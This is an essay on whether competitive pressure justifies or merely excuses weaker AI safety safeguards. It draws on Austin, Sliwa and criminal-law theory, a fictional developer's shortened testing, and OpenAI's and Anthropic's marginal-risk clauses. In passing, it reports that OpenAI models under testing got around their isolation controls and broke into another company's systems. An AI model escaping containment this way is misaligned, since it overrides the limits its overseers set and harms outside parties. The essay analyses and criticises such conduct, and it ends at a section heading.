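# Competitive pressure as an excuse, not a justification, for weaker AI safety

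## Justification and excuse: two answers to a charge of wrongdoing

Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing customers, funding, staff or technical position to rivals who take fewer precautions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often cite it when critics ask why their safeguards are not stronger. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers distinguish two replies to an accusation of wrongdoing. Someone who offers a justification argues that the act was not wrong, all things considered. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but argues that they do not deserve full blame for it, or any. A developer can use competitive pressure as either, and the choice makes a large difference to what it and its rivals may do next.

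Suppose a fictional developer, Pelham, plans eight weeks of safety testing for a new model. In the third week, it learns that a rival is about to release a comparable model after much lighter testing. Nobody threatens Pelham or gives it orders. It ends testing that Friday and releases the model. Suppose also that eight weeks was the safety standard for this kind of model until the news arrived. The safety standard is the level of precaution a developer ought to meet, whether or not any developer does.

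To justify the release, Pelham would argue that three weeks of testing was enough given that the rival's model was about to go on sale, so releasing was the right decision. If it offered an excuse instead, Pelham would admit that three weeks was too little and that it should have finished the test, but argue that, because a rival was about to release, it is unfair to blame Pelham as if it had cut the test for no reason.

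Real pleas seldom make clear whether they offer a justification or an excuse. In 2015 Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, testified to the Irish parliament about the bank's lending before the 2008 crash. He said that if the bank had stopped making loans, its competitors would have taken the customers within a week. Silver and Garofalo quote the testimony in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* and remark that it is not quite an admission of wrongdoing or a plea for excuse. Gleeson left open whether the lending was all right or merely understandable. An AI developer that says "We had no choice" leaves the same question open about its own conduct.

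### Austin's two defences

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. The paper considers how someone accused of doing something bad might respond. He can justify the act by admitting that he did it and arguing that it was good, or at least permissible in the circumstances. Or he can offer an excuse, admitting that the act wasn't good but arguing that "he did it" leaves too much out, perhaps because somebody nudged him or it was partly an accident. Someone accused of dropping a tea-tray gives a justification if he says "Yes, but an emotional storm was about to break out", and an excuse if he says "Yes, but there was a wasp."

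In a footnote, Austin separates two things people mean by blame. When I blame you for breaking the vase, I may be disapproving of the breaking or holding you responsible for it. A justification answers the disapproval, and an excuse answers the charge of responsibility. Critics who "blame Pelham" could likewise mean that the test was too short or that Pelham is at fault for this, and a good answer to one complaint may not answer the other.

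Austin also thought that few excuses clear anyone completely. The average excuse, he wrote, gets us "only out of the fire into the frying pan". If I have broken your dish, my best defence may be clumsiness, which is itself a criticism. "We panicked" would likewise reduce one charge against Pelham by conceding another.

Austin found that "mitigation" was ambiguous between partial justification and partial excuse. It is more useful to reserve the word for a partial excuse, which reduces blame without removing it and leaves the act just as wrong. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justifications and Reasons*, explains partial justification in terms of reasons. Someone with a complete justification had reasons for the act strong enough to prevail over the reasons against it, while someone with a partial justification had some reasons for it, but not enough. If the rival's release gave Pelham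 a real but insufficient reason to hurry, then cutting the test was still wrong, but less wrong than it would have been without the release.

An exemption is a third kind of defence. As Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, puts it, to establish an exemption is to show that the standards for responsible agents did not apply to the person at the time. Severe insanity and early childhood are the usual examples. A company with a safety team, a written test plan and a board that meets to discuss both will not want to claim that it was incapable of responding to reasons. (Whether a company is the sort of thing that can have an excuse at all, as its managers can, is a harder matter.)

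Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* contrasts justifications and excuses with diplomatic immunity, which protects a person from consequences without exculpating him. A developer that replies "no statute required eight weeks" offers something closer to immunity. The reply may be true and may keep the company out of court, but it does not address whether the company did wrong.

### What depends on the choice

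Justification and excuse differ first in whether other developers may do the same. A justification rests on facts about the situation, so it is available to everyone in that situation. If three weeks was right for Pelham because a rival was about to release, a shorter period may be right for the next developer, which now faces pressure from Pelham's own release. An excuse applies only to the developer that has it, so each developer that falls short has to show that blaming it in particular would be unfair, and none can cite Pelham's excuse as permission.

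Criminal lawyers worry about this too. *Justification versus Excuse*, a chapter of a criminal-law treatise, gives the example of a woman deciding whether to kill her abusive partner while he sleeps. She needs to know whether the law considers this justifiable, excusable or criminal, because people ought to choose justifiable acts over wrongful but excusable ones. A legal system that confuses the labels presents improper conduct as proper. Third parties also need to know which label applies. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024), a philosophical article on the criminal law, reports the common view that others may help with a justified act but not a merely excused one, and may use force to prevent an excused offence but not a justified one. An outside testing firm that Pelham asks to sign off on the shortened test faces a milder version of this problem. It may help if the cut is justified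 but should refuse if the cut is only excusable, even if its staff sympathise with Pelham.

A developer that was justified in shortening a test should do the same at the next release if the same facts recur, whereas one that was only excused has admitted that the reasons favoured the full test. It should therefore finish the test next time and try to avoid the same situation. *Excuse, justification and collapse* adds two limits. People who are seriously at fault for creating the condition they plead do not get the full benefit of the excuse (this is called prior fault), and people who act only because they expect to be excused lose it. So nobody can sensibly plan to be excused. If Pelham's published safety policy allowed shorter tests whenever a rival moved first, that rule would need a justification, because planning to rely on an excuse means deciding in advance to do wrong.

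Whether Pelham has an excuse or a justification also affects what it owes to people it harms. Suppose the five missing weeks would have exposed a flaw that fraudsters later use to empty customers' bank accounts. If Pelham has only an excuse, it wronged those customers and would naturally owe them an apology and compensation. Duties like these, which outlast an excuse, are called residual duties. If Pelham was justified, the case for repair is weaker, though there may still be one. Gardner points out that a justification defeats the reasons against an act without cancelling them, so someone who acted rightly may still have something to regret.

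A justification changes what the standard requires in the circumstances. If Pelham was justified, three weeks of testing was acceptable for a developer facing a less careful competitor. Most frontier developers face one most of the time, so the eight-week standard would rarely apply. If Pelham was only excused, the standard is still eight weeks and Pelham failed to meet it.

### Why an excuse reduces blame

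On the standard definition, a person has an excuse when their action was morally wrong but they are not morally culpable for it. *Being Fully Excused*, a paper on the nature of excuses, quotes this definition from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. The definition does not explain why tiredness, fear or ignorance should excuse someone when greed does not.

Excuses in general cannot be explained by saying that excused people could not help what they did, although this fits someone in a psychotic episode fairly well. *Excuse, justification and collapse* describes two problems with the explanation. First, some people deserve an excuse although they were in full control. A person with specialist training might stay calm while criminals credibly threaten her family, think the matter through and give in, and it would be arbitrary to deny her the defence that a more excitable person would get. Second,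 a temptation that almost nobody could resist does not excuse, even if the tempted person had as little self-control as someone who is excused. Paulina Sliwa, a philosopher who has written one of the main accounts of excuses, says in Sidney Sussex College's *What's your excuse?* that "it was too tempting" never works. This matters for Pelham because competitive pressure usually involves both threat and temptation. Its fear of losing existing customers might count towards an excuse, but the attraction of reaching the market before its rival would not.

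Many philosophers explain excuses by fairness. Silver and Garofalo are drawn to the view that blame is unfair when we would hope to escape it ourselves in the same situation. *Excuse, justification and collapse* turns this idea into two standards, one for wrongness and one for culpability. An act is wrong when the reasons count decisively against it, given the weight an "ordinary reasonable agent" would give them. This imaginary person understands the facts, controls her emotions, acts on her judgments, counts everyone's interests equally, and will make a significant but limited sacrifice to do the right thing. To judge culpability, we ask how much weight we could fairly and humanely expect the actual person to give those same reasons. We relax one or more of the assumptions where she suffers from a weakness or disturbance that we find sympathetic.

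In the article's example, Janice works in a hospital, and a mobster threatens to beat up her son unless she steals expensive medical equipment. If the theft would do substantially more harm than the beating, after allowing for the chance that the threat is empty, then stealing is wrong. But we do not expect a mother to weigh her son's safety as a stranger would, and probably do not want her to, so she is less culpable than the size of the wrong would suggest. Her defence is duress, which is roughly the claim that one did wrong because of a threat that a person of reasonable firmness would not have resisted.

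Another account of excuses concerns what we can infer about a person from a wrong act. If Jill puts poison in Mary's tea, we infer that Jill meant her harm. Silver and Garofalo observe that this inference fails if Jill spooned the poison from a bag that somebody else had labelled "sugar". Sliwa (2019), in *The Power of Excuses*, gives the most developed theory of this type. It relies on present-directed intentions, which are intentions about what to do right now and control action in a way that desires do not. If you see me out running, you can't infer that I don't want to be working on my paper, but you can infer that I don't intend to be working on it at this moment, because if I did I would be at my desk. Similarly, when someone does wrong, we normally infer that she lacked a morally adequate intention at that moment. An excuse is any consideration that blocks this inference. Someone who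 spills your shopping because she tripped has an excuse, since she did intend to carry it for you. For Sliwa, excuses change how others may respond to a wrong, but some response is always appropriate.

She rejects the older view that an excuse shows the act to be out of character. If you have betrayed my secret, being generally discreet does not excuse you. A good record on earlier models is one of the first things a company in Pelham's position would mention. That record may be relevant to whether anyone should trust Pelham in future, but it does not excuse this release.

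Sliwa's own theory gives Pelham little support either. According to a University of Cambridge summary of her work, she holds that defendants who plead duress or provocation had an adequate intention, but fear or anger kept them from acting on it. Pelham's managers met, looked at the rival's launch date and decided to stop testing, so nothing kept them from acting on their intention. They could instead appeal to Morgan's (2025) reply to Sliwa in *The Power of Care*, which argues that some people with a neutral or even bad intention are excused because they cared as they ought. Pelham would then have to show signs of care, for example that it spent its three weeks on the most dangerous capabilities and warned customers about what it had left untested. The rival's release date alone is weak evidence of such care, because it mainly shows that Pelham cared about losing customers.

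Finkelstein's 1995 article *Duress* gives a description that suits deliberate choices better. She thinks Austin's division leaves out a possibility. A defendant can accept responsibility for the deed and admit that it was bad, but argue that it was understandable and should not be punished. Finkelstein counts this as a kind of excuse and includes duress in it, because people who give in to threats often act from traits we approve of, such as loyalty or prudence. If Pelham has an excuse, it is probably of this kind. The fairness account can also allow for it, because that account does not require anyone to have lost control.

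### The threat of collapse

There is a serious argument that the two defences are not separate. *Excuse, justification and collapse* opens with a mobster who threatens to slash your face unless you lie in court to clear a member of his crew. You could hide or go to the authorities, but you have children and do not trust the authorities to protect you. You lie. It seems natural to say that the perjury was wrong, because the certain evil of false testimony outweighs the risk of a later, non-deadly attack, and that you have an excuse. But if we sympathise enough to spare you punishment, why not go further and say that your act was permissible? Perjury would still be wrong in general, with an exception for lying in response to a credible threat that many people would not manage to resist.

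Pelham's lawyers can use the same redescription. They can defend ending a test early when a less careful competitor is days from release, and say that this narrower kind of act is fine, without defending cuts to safety tests in general. Writers on business have classified the same pressure both as a justification and as an excuse. Silver and Garofalo compare competitive markets with Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", a condition in which no common authority keeps people to the rules. They note that Green, in 1991, took agents in that condition to be justified and that Heath, in 2018, took them to be excused, while Hobbes himself was unclear.

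Some philosophical theories unintentionally collapse the distinction between justification and excuse. R. Jay Wallace held that moral obligations govern our choices more than our outward acts, and that someone under duress has not merely chosen to do *x* but has chosen *x*-rather-than-*y*. If that choice was compatible with her obligations, she has an excuse. Sliwa objects that if the choice was permissible, she has a justification and needs no excuse. In one of Sliwa's examples, a villain holds a gun to my head and threatens to kill my child unless I compliment his hideous sweater. I tell the lie, and I have done nothing wrong. In another, a witness gives in to police intimidation and testifies falsely, and an innocent person goes to prison. The threats against her were serious, but less serious than years in prison. She ought to have refused, though the intimidation may still excuse her.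 A theory that gives both people the same defence misses a distinction we need, between acting permissibly and having an excuse for acting wrongly.

*Excuse, justification and collapse* concludes that the prospects for showing decisively, within morality, that the distinction between justification and excuse does not collapse look bleak unless one first adopts a substantive theory of what makes acts wrong. It is more hopeful about criminal law, because a legislature deciding what to prohibit may properly weigh institutional considerations that have no place in judging how much one frightened person could be expected to do. So the law can have good grounds both for refusing to permit an act and for going easy on someone who committed it. AI safety standards plausibly resemble law in this respect. A government or company writes a standard for many future cases and has to consider how easily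 every developer could claim an exception for competition. That is a reason not to build the exception into the standard, but it has little bearing on how harshly to judge Pelham.

Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, separates the legal categories from the moral ones. The orthodox view among criminal-law theorists was that a justified defendant had done nothing morally wrongful, while an excused defendant had acted wrongfully but was not morally blameworthy. Berman argues that, for the purposes of criminal law, the distinction is only that a justified action is not criminal, while an excused defendant has committed a criminal act but is not punishable. He draws on the difference between conduct rules, which govern how people should behave, and decision rules, which govern how officials should treat those who have misbehaved. A regulator could keep eight weeks as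 its conduct rule and adopt a decision rule that lowers fines for developers who fell short under heavy competition. Berman also warns that disputes apparently about the concept of justification are often about policy, so a developer cannot settle whether its conduct was acceptable by arguing about what the word means.

Edwards explores the view that a justification contains an excuse, although people commonly think of an excuse as the weaker plea that remains when a justification fails. On the view he explores, a person is justified only if there was an undefeated reason for the act, meaning one that the considerations against it did not outweigh or otherwise defeat, and the person would have had an excuse even without that reason. He offers this view chiefly to those who think courts should acquit people because they are not at fault. In his sense, a person is at fault when her practical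 reasoning, the way she got from her beliefs to her act, reflects badly on her.

In one of Edwards's examples, a doctor performs laser eye surgery to improve a patient's sight, believing that the patient has not consented, when in fact the patient has. On what Edwards calls the simple view, the doctor is justified because the facts happened to support what she did. Edwards holds that she is not justified, because a doctor who thinks she lacks consent should not operate. He makes the same point with an act that has one reason against it, of weight 99, and two reasons for it, one of weight 100 from the interests of others and one of weight 1 from the agent's own. The facts favour the act, 101 to 99. But an agent who is unaware of the weightier reason for the act, and does it for the lesser one despite the reason against, is still badly at fault.

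An apparent counterexample comes from the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester, who writes that some acts can be justified without being excusable at all. He cites the English case in which a court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins knowing that one of them would die within minutes. Edwards replies by supposing that the twin whom the surgeons hope to save has an undetectable allergy to a drug they use, so that both die. The operation then has no justification, but surely the surgeons have an excuse, because it was reasonable for them to try. The original operation would therefore have been excusable if both twins had died, as his view implies.

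This is awkward for a developer that finds its justification afterwards. Pelham might cut the test to protect its sales, and researchers might show a year later that its early release happened to draw users away from a much more dangerous product. On Edwards's view Pelham would still not have been justified, because it knew nothing of that benefit and had no adequate ground for what it did. Gardner reaches the same verdict more simply, because he requires that the reason that justifies an act also be the agent's own reason for doing it. He cites *R v Dadson* (1850), in which a man who shot at a felon had no justification because he did not know of the felony when he fired. The internal record of a decision is therefore important in practice. If the minutes of Pelham's meeting record only a discussion of sales, a later argument about public benefit comes too late to justify the release.

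### A test for sorting a plea

None of this requires waiting for philosophers to agree. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* sets out three questions for criminal cases in a fixed order: whether the act violated a norm, whether the violation was justified, and whether the actor is personally accountable. *Excuse, justification and collapse* supplies what the entry leaves vague, namely how to tell an answer to the second question from an answer to the third. Put together and adapted to a developer, they give this:

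1. Leaving aside the fact the developer pleads, did it fall short of the safety standard? If it did not, there is nothing to defend.
2. Does the plea depend on the claim that a reasonable person with no stake in the company, knowing that fact, would find the lower precaution acceptable? If so, it is a justification, and it stands or falls with that claim.
3. If not, does the plea depend on the claim that it would be unfair to expect this developer to have acted fully on the reasons for the higher precaution? Then it is an excuse, or mitigation if the unfairness is only partial.

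A single event, such as a rival's release, can support several claims, so we need to classify each claim rather than the event. Pelham might make any of the following.

| What Pelham cites | What it bears on | Kind of plea |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will expose the public to most of the same risk anyway | How much harm the other five weeks of tests would prevent | Justification |
| Pelham would lose customers and perhaps its next round of funding | How much loss one can fairly expect a developer to accept | Excuse or mitigation |
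| The managers were frightened and had barely slept | How well they could weigh the reasons | Mitigation |
| Being first would have been very profitable | Only how tempting the release was | None |

The claim about public risk is the marginal-risk argument, which needs separate examination. The claim about lost customers is the one most likely to be confused between justification and excuse. A person with no stake in Pelham would give the company's losses some weight, because its employees and investors have interests too. If the testing in weeks four to eight was meant to check only whether the model's jokes were in poor taste, those losses might well be enough to justify the shorter test. But if it was meant to check whether the model would help an attacker break into a hospital's network, one company's revenue does not come close to outweighing the risk to patients. Pelham then looks more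 like Sliwa's intimidated witness than like the man complimenting a sweater, because it has moved a serious danger onto other people to avoid a smaller loss of its own.

No test can stop someone from insisting that the reasonable person in the second question should give much more weight to the fear of losing a market. But they must then accept the consequences of a justification, including that next month Pelham's rival may cite Pelham's release and test for two weeks. A quick way to tell which plea a developer is making is to ask whether it would accept the same reasoning from a competitor or print it in its own safety policy. If it would do neither, it does not believe the shorter test was right.

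If the missing weeks did concern hospital networks and the minutes mention only customers, Pelham's plea is an excuse. Whether it is a good one depends on how much commercial loss a developer should be ready to bear and on what is at stake, because how serious a wrong is affects which excuses are acceptable. Austin noticed that a person may plead inadvertence after treading on a snail, but not after treading on a baby.

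## The argument that rivals' conduct makes weaker safeguards right

Pelham's minutes mention only customers, so Pelham has at most an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic offer a more ambitious defence. Both say in their published safety policies that if a rival's safeguards are weak, weaker safeguards at their own company could be the right choice for the public. These provisions cannot work as excuses, because they concern future decisions and nobody can sensibly plan to rely on an excuse.

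### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises a revision it made that April. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions. It has to:

- establish by rigorous checks that the rival's release really has changed the risks;
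- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
- judge that the change adds nothing significant to the total danger of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows adjustments only in the area where the rival's system is dangerous, such as biology or cybersecurity. All four conditions concern either the risk to the public or the public's ability to check OpenAI's reasoning, and none mentions OpenAI's revenue. The clause therefore has the form of a justification, since it depends on the claim that someone with no stake in OpenAI would find the lower safeguards acceptable.

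The promise to stay more protective than the rival can still allow large cuts to safeguards. If several developers adopted the same clause and an outsider then released a model with almost no safeguards, each of them could weaken its own to just above the outsider's level and still keep the promise. The least careful company in the industry would roughly determine how strong everyone else's safeguards were. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, so the clause depends heavily on how well OpenAI assesses that risk.

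OpenAI also considers rivals earlier, when its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same danger thresholds. None of the four conditions applies to this judgment, so on a literal reading, a careless rival could lower what counts as sufficient without OpenAI ever announcing an adjustment. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, allows or discourages, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. If they are right, a clause for relaxing the requirements matters less than it seems, because the requirements were never firm.

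The clause may not last. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to two recent developments: OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing, and there was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the existing framework. On 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

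### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic at first rejected the argument. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) measured a model's danger against a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. Under the policy, a model might need less protection later if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But a footnote ruled out counting the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic wrote that the fact that those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

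A safety standard can count a search engine but ignore a rival's chatbot that gives the same information, because rivals' models result from the decisions that such a standard is meant to govern. If each developer lowers its standard whenever another does, the standards no longer restrain anyone.

Version 1.0 did have an exception for an "extreme emergency", though it would not have covered an ordinary commercial competitor. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help in the defence, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

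Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, trace how this exception grew in the second version of the policy. Under the May 2025 wording, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the marginal-risk argument, that a developer may relax its safeguards because rivals already impose most of the risk and it adds little. Anthropic had forbidden that calculation in its 2023 footnote.

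In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, but the new one did not. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company could hardly meet the most demanding safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND called the highest of RAND's own security standards "currently not possible".

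This last reason is about ability. If nobody can protect a model against the best-equipped state attackers, no developer is at fault for failing to do so. But a developer that cannot protect a model can still decline to build it, as Anthropic had committed to doing in 2023. To defend building the model anyway, a developer needs an argument that declining would be worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains a version of this argument. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which overall risk depends on many developers, and says its previous policy bound it regardless of what the others did. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic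 adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore contains an argument for a future choice, without reporting that the facts already support it.

The July text defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's systems pose relatively lower risks in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this analysis to go ahead, its regular Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe both its advocacy for regulation and the benefits of continuing. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, however small its share of the overall risk. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees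 the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

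| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Strong evidence | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
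| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, with no promise to delay |

The table has no row for a developer with several careful competitors and one careless one close behind, which is the case the marginal-risk argument is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it does not commit to doing so.

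OpenAI and Anthropic also put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI starts from its full requirements and may lower them only after rigorously confirming a rival's conduct. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from a high level too. It now starts from a lower one and adopts stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Uncertainty about rivals therefore keeps the stronger safeguards in place under OpenAI's clause but leaves them optional under Anthropic's appendix.

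### The argument, premise by premise

With the steps written out, the marginal-risk argument looks like this:

1. What matters is the total risk that AI imposes on the world, whoever causes it.
2. Rivals with weak safeguards will impose most of that risk whatever this developer does.
3. Dropping a safeguard would add only a little to the total.
4. Keeping it would cost the developer its place at the frontier, where its safety research and influence reduce the total by more than that.

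If all four are true, the developer should drop the safeguard.

The focus on total risk is attractive because potential victims have little reason to care whose model harms them. Someone could object that each developer is responsible for what its own model does, even if a rival is more reckless. Anthropic's 2023 footnote seems to express this view. There is no need to settle this old ethical disagreement here, because the argument has enough problems even if only total risk matters.

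Much of the trouble with this argument is that it treats rivals' conduct as fixed. Anthropic's definition relies on the word "unavoidably", but its account of the policy's history suggests that developers influence one another. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and considers this a success. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks. If a strict policy can lead rivals to strengthen their safeguards, a relaxed one can presumably lead them to weaken theirs, and a developer that relaxes a safeguard has to include that effect in the risk it adds. This influence has limits, since a developer indifferent to safety is unlikely to change course because Anthropic kept a filter in place.

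How much risk a developer adds by dropping a safeguard depends on the type of risk. If four widely available models will already explain how to carry out a certain attack, a fifth that does so gives attackers almost nothing new. Other risks accumulate, because each additional model might be stolen or act in ways its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face breach was of this second type. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards so that it could test their cyber abilities fully, got around the controls meant to isolate them. That breach would have added just as much harm even if a rival had been careless too. The marginal-risk argument is therefore much stronger for relaxing a filter on information that is available elsewhere than for relaxing security or monitoring.

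The claim about staying at the frontier is the hardest to check. A company with no advanced models could plausibly do less useful research on how such models go wrong. But only the benefit of dropping the particular safeguard counts, and a company that would survive a few weeks' delay cannot count its entire research programme as the benefit of avoiding that delay. OpenAI's response to the summer's events is a small piece of evidence. It paused about two weeks of training, put its largest frontier run on hold and, by Constantin's account, made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. By 1 September it was describing the stronger safeguards it intended to release Astra with. This tells us little about a year-long pause, but it shows that a frontier developer can accept some delay and expense and still have a model to release.

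The case for keeping a responsible developer at the frontier also depends on the developer taking more care than the company that would replace it, but each safeguard it gives up to stay there reduces that advantage.

### A worked example

Suppose the feared event is an AI-assisted attack on hospital networks that would kill 5,000 people. Releasing a model with a certain filter adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of such an attack in a given year, and releasing it without the filter adds 1 point. Pelham has four rivals, none of which uses the filter. If Pelham uses it, the total risk is 4.2%. If Pelham removes it, the total is 5%. (Chances this small very nearly add up, and the example assumes that the risks do not overlap.)

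Removing the filter multiplies Pelham's own contribution to the risk by five and adds 0.8 points to the total, or 40 expected deaths a year. Pelham can truthfully say that this raises the total by less than a fifth, and that its rivals cause most of the risk. But it still has to weigh those 40 deaths against the cost of the filter, and they count for no less because its rivals already cause 200.

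The calculation so far leaves out the benefit of staying at the frontier. Suppose the filter would drive away so many customers that Pelham had to close a research group whose work lowers the total by one percentage point. The total is then 4% without the filter (5 minus 1), compared with 4.2% if Pelham keeps the filter and loses the group. Removing the filter prevents 10 expected deaths a year, so Pelham is justified. But if the group's work lowers the total by only half a point, the total without the filter is 4.5%, and removing it causes 15 more expected deaths a year. The whole justification depends on an estimate that Pelham's own employees make and that nobody can make with much precision.

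Then let all five developers reason in the same way, starting from a position where all of them use the filter.

| Developers without the filter | Total yearly risk | Added by the latest removal | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 80% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.8 points | 44% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 31% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 24% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.8 points | 19% |

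Every removal adds the same 40 expected deaths a year, but each increases the existing total by a smaller percentage than the one before. So a developer that reasons about its share of the risk will find the argument more persuasive as more of its rivals act on it.

The research benefit does not justify what the five did as a group. If all five had kept the filter, none would have lost customers to a rival without one, and all could have kept their research groups. Once all five have dropped it, their competitive position is the same as before, but there are 200 more expected deaths a year.

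A developer that sincerely wanted to reduce total risk would also have no reason to go first. With four careful rivals, it has no careless competitor to keep up with. Somebody has to start for a different reason, most likely money, so the argument can justify only those who follow. (A follower might instead complain that it should not have to lose out to companies that break the rules. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called breaking a rule on that ground a "defensive violation". It is a claim about fairness to the developer, and public risk does not come into it.)

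Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that the remedy has to be joint. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and OpenAI wants developers to act collectively, alongside government measures, to control the pace of frontier development. A collective action problem is a reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't by itself show that a developer may lower its safeguards while there is none. Only a favourable result from the calculations above would support that conclusion.

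### The case for Anthropic's rewrite, and the case against

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the February rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They think the collective action problem is real, and they compare three options Anthropic had. It could honour its commitment to pause, which in its own view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, but that would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly, explain why and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already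 in place.

Williams and Freund still have substantial worries. They think dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted the collective action it says is missing. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and defends the release anyway, that will not have the same effect. Other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. Some people thought the old commitment was binding despite its escape clause, and Anthropic did not correct them, so they now have less reason to trust the new commitments. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

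The point about honesty is a good one, but it only defends rewriting the document. If Anthropic one day releases a model with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry, it will have to justify that release on the facts, and having been frank about the possibility will not be enough. The incentive that Williams and Freund see in the old escape clause also remains, because the July text still lets Anthropic rely on marginal risk. Requiring the board and the Trust to approve such a decision should help. Outside review would help too, but Anthropic commits to one only in narrow circumstances, and in most cases it would be judging its own estimate.

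### When the argument succeeds and when it fails

Suppose a developer argues that rivals' conduct makes it right to weaken a particular safeguard, and the argument is sound because the risks overlap almost completely, rivals would not have behaved differently, and the safeguard was blocking a good deal of valuable use. Then the safety standard in that situation was lower, and the developer has nothing to excuse.

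Suppose instead that the argument is unsound but the developer reasonably believed it. Perhaps it tested its rivals' models carefully and concluded that they already gave attackers the same help, but it was wrong for a reason no one could have been expected to foresee. Releasing the model was then wrong, but the developer has an excuse, like Edwards's surgeons, who could not have detected the allergy. Its excuse is that it made a reasonable mistake. Competitive pressure is no part of that excuse, because a developer with no commercial worries could have misread the same tests.

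The belief is reasonable only if the evidence supported it at the time, and a company that stands to gain from a conclusion should check it harder than usual. Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, largely accept its general reasoning, which is some evidence that a reasonable person can. But someone can agree that a collective action problem exists without agreeing that one particular release adds little risk. Once researchers show that the estimate was wrong, a developer that carries on can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. Even an honest misjudgement does not always excuse a developer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that monitoring was not running on the model behind the Hugging Face breach because the company had underestimated what the model could do. How far that excuses OpenAI depends on whether the company had good grounds for its low estimate.

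A developer may also not have reasonably believed the argument. It may never have compared its model with its rivals', or it may have set the release date before asking for the risk analysis. Pelham is in this position, since its managers discussed only customers. It can plead only that a rival's imminent release put it under too much pressure to be fully to blame.

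## What duress requires and why it excuses

Duress is the legal defence closest to Pelham's plea. Courts let only a few kinds of pressure excuse a crime. Nobody is likely to prosecute Pelham for ending a test early, and moral blame need not follow the criminal law. But most of the judges' reasons for limiting the defence also apply outside a courtroom.

### The elements in law

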